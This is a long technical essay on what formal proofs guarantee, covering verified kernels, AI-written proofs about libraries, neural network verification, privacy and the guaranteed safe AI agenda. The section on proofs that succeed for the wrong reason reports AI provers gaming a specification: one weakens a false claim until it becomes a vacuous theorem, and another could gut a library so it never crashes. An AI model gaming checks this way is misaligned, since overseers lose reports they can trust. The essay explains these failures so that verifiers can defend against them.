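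The Wi-Fi case is harder to blame on careless programming. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved this exchange secure in 2005. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make devices start using the same key again, which weakened the encryption. The attack was consistent with the proof, which showed that the key stayed secret and that nobody could forge the messages. The proof covered how the two sides agree on a key but not what a device does when it begins to use one. Nobody had written down this missing condition in the twelve years between the proof and the attack. It was fixably unmet, because manufacturers could correct the problem with software updates.

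Verification can also protect a system when most of its software is unverified. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and used seL4 to separate critical components from the rest. In a 2015 test, professional attackers who were given access to one part of the helicopter's computer system could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. The test could have exposed a false assumption about the hardware or the configuration, which further proof could not have done. But it shows only that one team failed in the time it had, and the proofs did not cover whether the helicopter would fly safely.

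### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. CompCert's proofs, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Few developers could afford this.

Language models suit writing proofs because a computer checks the result. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage it.

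By autumn 2026, two researchers at MIT could verify a whole kernel in 102 days with the help of AI agents. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they proved properties of xv6, a small Unix-style system used for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

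The xv6 proof covers the boot code, the assembly code, address translation and devices that write straight to memory, all of which seL4's proofs assume work correctly. seL4's developers had written that combining all these in a single framework still posed significant scientific challenges. The xv6 proof is weaker in other respects, because it does not show that one program cannot learn another's secrets or that the system will ever respond to a command.

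The guarantee also depends on a more detailed description of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal model of RISC-V, an openly published processor design, and found a bug in it. A proof that relied on the faulty part could have been valid but not true of a real processor. Their additions to the model, such as the one for shared memory, need the same scrutiny.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

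Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

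The project took its specifications from fuzz tests that developers already had. A fuzz test is a small program that passes random data to a library to see whether anything crashes. Running it a billion times still leaves most inputs untried, so Claude instead had to prove that the test would pass on every input up to a certain size. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scope of the result.

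| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs, some after Claude had patched bugs in the libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Property | The program exits normally, with no memory error or failed assertion | Whether its output is right, unless the test checks that |
| Machine | A model of a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded Linux program, with all its code in one file | Other processors, and programs that run several threads or load shared code |

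This is a substantial guarantee. Some of the hundreds of bugs Claude found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. Some tests also check more than crashes, such as whether a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the proof then covers that property for every input.

But each test calls its library in one particular way. Lim and colleagues invented a small library to show what this can miss. Its reading function should never copy more bytes than remain in a file, but it mistakenly uses the file's total length as the limit. The fuzz test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read the whole file remains, so the total length is the right limit and the proof succeeds. But if an ordinary program reads a 64-byte file in pieces of 40 bytes, only 24 bytes remain after the first piece. The function still copies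 another 40, reading 16 bytes beyond the end. The proof is correct, but the library still has the kind of memory error it seemed to exclude.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a program that turns its input into a sequence of calls, in any order that the library's rules permit. A proof about that program would cover every proper use of the library. They have written such programs for 29 libraries. AI agents worked out the rules from code and documentation, and people checked the results. These programs will be harder to verify because the proof must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. Someone also has to decide which uses are proper, and if the rules wrongly forbade a second read, the proof would again miss the error.

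Proofs that take little work to produce therefore satisfy some conditions much better than others. A checker catches mistakes in an argument of any length, and the reduced effort lets engineers prove things they used to assume, such as the correctness of boot code. Neither the checker nor the reduced effort helps engineers much in choosing what to prove.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

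An AI agent whose task is to make a proof succeed may do so by changing the statement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a benchmark task in which an AI model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The model translated the claim but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the premise can never hold and the false claim became a theorem.

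This proof is vacuous, and Mei and Douglas's placeholder test would catch it. Trying to prove the opposite conclusion would also catch it, because Lean would accept "3ˣ⁺² is not 51" from the same premise. Looking for an example that satisfies the premises is more informative, because someone who tries to find such a natural number x will soon see that none exists.

For software, a run of the program can serve as the example. The xv6 theorem limits what may appear on the screen but does not require anything to appear, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can start xv6 in an emulator, type a command and see the expected reply. This rules out a kernel that does nothing, but it would not reveal a contradiction in their mathematical model of the machine. Checking for one would require an example of a run within the model itself. Engineers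 can also plant a bug that violates the intended property and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

Separating the choice of statement from the search for a proof removes much of the temptation to choose a statement that is easy to prove. In the project on 123 libraries, a program generated each specification, so Claude could not weaken it. Claude could still have changed a library so that it did nothing and so never crashed. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

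A contradiction can also come from the proof checker's software. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reports a bug in Lean involving a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme request, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A user could prove from the definition that the result was empty, and prove by running the compiled version that it was not. From that contradiction, the user could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

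The bug was outside the small core program that checks Lean proofs. Exploiting it required an optional command that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and Lean lists that extra assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on. The developers fixed the bug within five days. Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker is reasonable as long as somebody reads the listed assumptions.

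### Matching the model to the program people run

Few users run the exact programs that Anthropic and Theorem verified. Most computers and phones have x86 or ARM processors, and most Linux programs load a standard library called glibc while running. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic acknowledges this. The compiled program on a user's machine is then different from the one in the theorem, so the proof does not establish its safety, though it may well be just as safe.

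Leip's team at the security company Zellic, with its partner V12, has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Using a realistic library and processor made the proof harder. The routine that compares two pieces of text had 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V library, but 316 in the version that glibc chose for the team's processor. The theorem assumes one specific model of processor and an operating system on which requests for memory never fail. It allows the program to crash during startup, but any run that gets past startup must end as specified. A user can check the processor, but whether the system will run out of memory depends on what else it is doing.

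The connection is weaker still when an AI model writes the mathematical description by reading the source code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model a widely used program called Etcd. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the program.

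Developers can test a description before proving anything about it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. They compared each copy with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that could let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt memory. Testing cannot show that a copy is right on every input, so a proof about the copy may not hold for CPython on untested inputs.

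Google's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service, avoids copying by starting from the machine code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that Signal's own unmodified software library, compiled for ARM, has several of the security properties its protocol is meant to provide. This kind of proof closes the gap left by the 2005 Wi-Fi proof, which covered the protocol but not what devices would do with it. Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof the agents wrote, but people do have to trust the specifications and processor description it rests on. These come to about 26,000 lines, more than twice the length of seL4's verified code.

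A guarantee proved about source code may also fail to hold for the software that users download. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes AI agents proving that 22 functions in a compression library make no invalid memory accesses, provided that other code calls them as specified. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in the same library by tampering with its build and release process. A proof about the source code would not have revealed this, because it assumes that users receive a faithful translation of that source. A proof about the released binary would remove that assumption, but proving memory safety would still not rule out a back door, which need not contain any memory errors. To exclude one, the developers would need a specification more like seL4's, which states everything the program may do.

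## Applying the checks to proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, into another, such as a score for each object the photo might show. Training sets the constants in the formula, called parameters, and large networks have billions of them. The formula is an exact mathematical object that a verifier can analyze, but nobody chose the parameters for reasons that a proof could follow. For many tasks, nobody can write the specification either. For example, no known formula identifies the photos that contain a pedestrian.

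### Proofs that cover every input

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its designers trained 45 small networks to replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of many of these networks, for example that a network's output is never "clear" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Such a property is close to what a user needs, because engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances, angles and speeds. The proofs do not show that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on the sensors and on how well the aircraft follow the advice.

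Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, like choosing the winners of a package auction. Most units in these networks compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a logic puzzle requires at least one of a, b and c to be true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such unit for each requirement, plus a few more units to exclude fractional inputs, outputs 0 only when its inputs solve the whole puzzle. A fast method for proving that such a network never outputs 0 would therefore also be a fast method for proving that a puzzle has no solution.

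Verifiers save time by computing ranges instead of exact values. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then outputs y₁ + y₂. The output equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that keeps only a range for each number computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for the output. It cannot confirm a specification that the output never exceeds 3, even though the network meets it.

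The verifier can recover by halving each input's range and treating the four combinations separately, since the computed output is then at most 3 in each. But the number of cases can double with each further cut. Better verifiers need fewer cuts because they track how each number depends on the original inputs. They also need a lot of memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin found ways to spread the load over two graphics processors.

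### Sizes and properties in the 2026 competition

Some of the ACAS Xu proofs originally took days, and others never finished. An annual competition now allows 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

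| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object recognisers | 466,000–7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
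| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole photo |

Size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do, because the property to be proved about the largest network in the competition is modest. Most of the properties concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one input don't change the label. A proof for one photo doesn't cover other photos or show that the label was right.

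Training a network so that proofs succeed also lowers its accuracy. One group of networks in the competition sorts tiny photos into ten categories, and those trained for larger changes to the photos perform worse. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 labels 83.5% of test photos correctly, and the winning program could prove the label both correct and robust for 66.0% of test photos. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

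*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, criticises the narrow and artificial threats in much of this work. Rain and fog change pixel values by far more than 1/255, and in patterns that no simple limit on those values describes. Some competition entries try to address this with a second network that generates the pictures. In one, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and a few numbers describing the surroundings, and the verifier checks that another network estimates the distance correctly. Engineers care about that property, but the proof covers only pictures that the generating network can produce. It applies to real roads only if they look like those pictures, which has to be shown with evidence from real roads.

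The verifier can also be wrong. A wrong answer in the competition loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, yet the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds its results, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software version. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics.

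### The gap to language models

The sentence classifier is the closest thing in the competition to a chatbot, and one version of it detects users asking whether they are talking to a person. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof begins after that step, with 30 numbers. The box in the specification is the smallest one that contains the numbers for a set of computer-generated paraphrases. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

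Proofs about whole language models are harder partly because their *attention* layers multiply pairs of varying numbers. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Verifiers usually enclose the product xy between flat surfaces, because those are easy to work with in later layers. At x = y = ½ the product is ¼, but even the best flat surfaces allow anything from 0 to ½, and the next layer's bounds are calculated from that wider range. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to combine such surfaces more tightly. They tested it on small classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and they describe the verification of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as still at "a very early stage".

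*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such proofs to the full 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The property is that the model's most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers inside the model are slightly disturbed. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead replaces one mechanism in a model of that size with a simple program and proves facts about the result for 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. Language models in current use have billions of parameters or more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible at that scale, so the gap in size may well close.

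The specification may be a more lasting problem. People who deploy a chatbot want to know that it won't help someone commit a crime, and an unchanged next word is only remotely connected with that. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, let a human or another network judge which answers are harmful, and look for limits on how often a model gives one. The simplest limit comes from sampling. If n independent answers to a prompt are all harmless, then with 99% confidence the chance of a harmful answer is at most

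1 − 0.005^(1/n).

For 10,000 answers, the limit is about 0.05%. It holds for a model of any size, but only if the judge is right and the prompt and settings stay the same. Users write their own prompts, which the limit doesn't cover. Nazeri and colleagues' own method proves a lower limit on the chance instead, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### Certificates from added noise

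*Randomised smoothing* also treats the network as a black box, but it does cover changes to the input. The operator makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the photo smaller than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise added to each pixel value, and p is the winner's share of the vote over all possible noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

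This holds because a change of size d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the network's votes switch at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and the winner's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z. With noise of 0.5 and a 99% vote, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. A change of 0.5 then leaves the winner with at least 91%, and a change must reach 1.16 to bring its share down to half.

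The conditions are easy for an operator to meet. She has to deploy the voting system itself, which multiplies the computation needed, and estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all voted the same way, she could be 99.9% confident only that the true share p is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23.

The radius covers little when a change is spread across a large photo. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all of them change equally, a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file records 256 levels, so the smallest change it can store is 1/255, or about 0.004. The certificate therefore does not cover making every pixel one level brighter, although it would cover changing a single value from 0 to 1.

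More noise would enlarge the radius, but to allow a change of 8/255 in every value with the same vote, σ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the full range from black to white. In 2020 two groups proved that other kinds of noise hardly help. Aounon Kumar and three colleagues studied a wide class of noise that disturbs each value independently. They showed that the largest change it can certify in every value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of values. Avrim Blum and three colleagues showed that if a certificate is to work with any network, the noise in nearly every value must grow in proportion to √n, whatever its distribution. But a larger photo also gives a network more pixels to average the noise over, which recovers some of the loss.

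These theorems have the form needed to show that a guarantee is structurally unreachable, because each covers a whole family of designs. But the families contain only methods that add noise and don't use the network's internal workings. The competition shows that verifiers that do examine those workings can certify such changes for networks trained to make such proofs easier, though so far on much smaller photos.

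### Guarantees that depend on past data

A doctor using a network to read scans may care more about how often it will be wrong than about tiny changes to the scans. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a list that has a chosen probability of containing the right one.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past scans with known diagnoses that it did not use to train its neural network. It gives each scan a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. The list then has at least a 90% probability of including the true diagnosis.

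The proof only requires counting. If the new patient is like the earlier ones, her scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. This holds for a network of any size or quality. A poor network produces longer lists, and a list of every possible diagnosis meets the guarantee but doesn't help the doctor.

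"Like the earlier ones" means that all orders of the 100 cases are equally likely. This condition fails if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to receive sicker patients, and *Science of Safe AI* warns that any new patient may differ from those in the training data. It also fails against an opponent who chooses inputs to fool the network. The hospital can watch for gradual changes by checking how often the eventual diagnosis was on the list, but it will not notice a change until the diagnoses come in. It can then recalibrate with recent cases, so the failure is often fixable.

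Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over patients. If the lists are right for 98% of a group that makes up four fifths of the patients, they can be right for only 58% of the rest and still average 90%.

### Short proofs and weak bounds

Researchers who study how neural networks produce their answers hope that explaining a network's workings will make proofs about it take less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention layer. Each network's only task was to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks did this by giving much more weight to larger numbers and then copying the number with the most weight.

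| Method of proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of how the network works | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were right 99.9% of the time, so the shorter proofs are correct but their guarantees are weaker. An explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. In one step, Gross and colleagues could replace a matrix by a simple pattern with little error. When they instead simplified each of the matrices multiplied to form it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation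 of why such errors don't build up.

A better argument can sometimes improve the bound without making the proof much longer. In one case, adding two quantities differently raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the trade-off between tightness and proof length as a way to judge explanations, since a good one should allow a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both.

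A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible texts 1,000 tokens long has over 4,700 digits. Any proof that covers all of them has to be a short one. However, the experiment tested only single-layer networks on one simple task, so it cannot show how much accuracy a short proof would lose in a large model, where errors can build up over more layers.

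### Theorems about what cannot be proved

Several recent papers argue that the obstacles are permanent, but their theorems have conditions too.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that once an AI system is expressive enough, checking whether its error rate is below a given limit takes exponential time in the worst case. Yao also argues that safe systems make up a vanishing fraction of all possible systems, and that no finite set of techniques makes every system safe.

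These results cover every possible system, but a developer needs a proof about only one. Fitting television stations into channels was also NP-hard, yet the FCC's software solved nearly all the cases that came up. Developers can also choose a design that makes proofs easier. The argument from scarcity has a similar weakness. Programs that sort a list correctly are a vanishingly small fraction of all programs, but students routinely write them because they don't choose programs at random. Training doesn't pick parameters at random either. Yao's results would matter more to a regulator who had promised to assess any system a company submitted.

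Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved in 2026 that no fixed, finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The result applies to systems that their operators never update, but it does not rule out making successful attacks rare or impractical to find.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself, which a classifier accepts or rejects. Suppose the classifier scores each change, and the scores for safe and unsafe changes follow normal curves with the same spread, with safe changes averaging one standard deviation higher. If the classifier may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, and only about 87 in a million safe changes would pass. Scrivens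 proves that if the permitted risk per change falls fast enough for the total risk to stay finite, the expected number of improvements is also finite, however long the system runs.

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in this way and that the overlap never shrinks. In three test systems, Scrivens measured averages less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, which would make the limit even tighter. But the limit is very sensitive to this gap. If longer testing could move the averages five standard deviations apart, about 600,000 safe changes in a million would get through by the same calculation. Nobody knows how far testing could separate them for a large AI system. Scrivens also notes exceptions, such as a permitted risk that falls very slowly.

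The limit does not apply to a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, as the verifier does in the guaranteed safe AI agenda. Scrivens describes a simple one. Suppose the present system has a safety margin m, and changing its parameters by a distance d alters its behaviour by at most L × d. Every change smaller than m/L is then safe. In a test that adjusted 147,456 parameters added to GPT-2, this gate accepted 35% of safe changes and, in theory, no unsafe ones. But the guarantee depends on L, which Scrivens only estimated for a test of that size. If the true L is larger, some of the accepted changes may be unsafe.

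### Training with the noise that the theorem requires

The conditions considered so far mostly depend on the world, such as how weather affects a photo or which patients arrive next. *Differential privacy* is unusual because it mainly requires random noise, which whoever trains the model can add.

The guarantee limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one piece of its training data. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that D′ has a blank in place of one piece. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

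Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that the model would probably have turned out much the same without that piece.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained in this way. Training consists of many small updates, each of which sums the adjustments computed from a batch of texts. Google capped the size of the adjustment from any one text, then added normally distributed noise in proportion to the cap. Each batch contained about 518,000 texts, so the noise could hide the effect of a single text while leaving patterns that thousands of them shared. The proof concerns only these updates, so it holds for any network, whatever the network has learned, and avoids the problems of size and specification that verifiers face.

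Google's model has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose an attacker tests whether a certain text was in the training data, and the test comes out positive 1% of the time when the text was absent. Since e² is about 7.4, the test can come out positive at most about 7.4% of the time when the text was present.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is less than users might assume. A longer document spans several sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For seven copies together, the standard rule raises ε from 2 to 14, which gives a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and practically no protection. Most documents appeared at most twice, for a factor of about 55. The theorem gives no useful protection to a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages. Google could have protected all the text about one person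 as a unit, but it would have had to identify that text and probably add more noise. The guarantee also doesn't cover the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google reused from earlier models and had built without differential privacy.

Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it output the next 50. The model produced no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model, trained without this protection, produced some. The result fits the theorem, although this kind of test could miss subtler leaks.

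The noise made the model considerably worse at other tasks.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, without the guarantee | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares VaultGemma's performance to that of models trained without privacy about five years earlier. Only part of the difference from Gemma 3 is due to the noise, since VaultGemma used the previous generation's training data and methods. The gap is largest in general knowledge, where a model has to recall particular facts, some of which may appear in only a few training texts.

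## Applying the checks to the guaranteed safe AI agenda

Proofs about a neural network cover its outputs, but whether an output does harm usually depends on what happens next. Switching off a power line may be safe at noon and cause a blackout at six, and nobody can tell which by examining the neural network. The guaranteed safe AI agenda therefore adds a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, called a world model, and requires a proof about the AI and its surroundings together.

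### The two founding proposals

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They want AI to write programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification, and they want computers, drones and laboratory machines to operate only when given such a proof. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate, so the plot could fail at any stage.

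Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other software would rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add binary numbers. A program turned the network's method into Python, and the researchers proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Addition has an exact, undisputed specification, which makes it much easier than most tasks people want AI to do.

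The next year Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 others in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but leaves open how developers build the AI itself. The AI can be a large network that nobody understands, provided that a *gatekeeper* checks its output before the output affects anything. Developers then don't have to verify the large network, which is not yet possible.

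Let π be the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns the pair (π, m) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier computes or estimates a range for ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if that range lies within agreed limits.

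The world model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the probability of an event. Engineers may know how often a transformer fails in a heatwave, for example, but nobody knows the probability of a cyberattack on a given day. The model can allow any probability within a range, and the proof must hold for every value in that range.

A certificate might guarantee that, for every behaviour the model m allows, the chance of a blackout in the next hour is at most one in a million. This is Ĝ in the rule for transferring a guarantee from a model to a real system. The assumption A is that the real grid behaves in one of the ways m allows, and the certificate contains no evidence for that.

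### Grading the components

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, learned by machine or fully audited by experts | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a proof that holds in every possible world |
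| Specification (0–7) | Human judges' intuitions, or plain language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties, or logic that uses learned concepts | Comprehensive written rules, or everything people want in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | Testing | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

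One system can have components at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing. Two systems could therefore both count as guaranteed safe but provide very different assurance. A high level in one component can't make up for a low level in another, since even a flawless proof provides little evidence about the world if the simulator it covers is inaccurate.

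### A certificate for an electricity grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) explains how the approach would work for an electricity grid. Grid operators keep spare power plants running because they don't know exactly how close the grid is to a blackout. An AI controller could reduce this waste, but *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating small energy devices, reports that the lack of safety guarantees keeps industry from adopting learned controllers.

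Suppose an AI controls a battery that holds 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) and earns money by selling some of the power.

1. *Specification.* Engineers and the grid operator agree that the battery must hold at least 20 MWh throughout the next hour, in case a power plant fails.
2. *World model.* From past data, they conclude that local demand will drain at most 5 MWh from the battery in any ten-minute period.
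3. *Proposal.* The AI proposes to sell x MWh in each of the six periods.
4. *Proof.* In the worst case the battery ends the hour with 60 − 6(5 + x) MWh. If x is 1, that leaves 24, so the plan passes. If x is 2, it leaves 18, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan.
5. *Monitoring.* While the plan runs, another program checks that the drain stays within 5 MWh.

The model only has to set a limit that the drain never exceeds, and doesn't have to predict the drain itself. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, stresses this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

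Monitoring helps only if the system can still recover when the monitor detects a problem. Suppose x is 1 and demand drains 7 MWh in the first period, leaving 52. If the drain stays at 7, stopping sales would still leave only 17 MWh at the end of the hour. A backup controller that could also start a generator supplying 2 MWh per period would leave 27. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the AI keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover it. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead, but someone has to prove that the backup works.

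### What has to be true

| Condition | In the battery example | Who must make it true |
|---|---|---|
| The world model allows everything that can happen, including attacks | The drain never exceeds 5 MWh | Modellers, as far as the world lets them |
| The specification captures harm | 20 MWh is enough, and nothing else matters | The people affected, and regulators |
| Someone can find the proof | A line of arithmetic | Engineers and AI provers |
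| The AI has no effects outside the model | It can only set the amount to sell | Whoever builds the containment |
| Institutions require certificates | The grid refuses uncertified controllers | Governments and companies |

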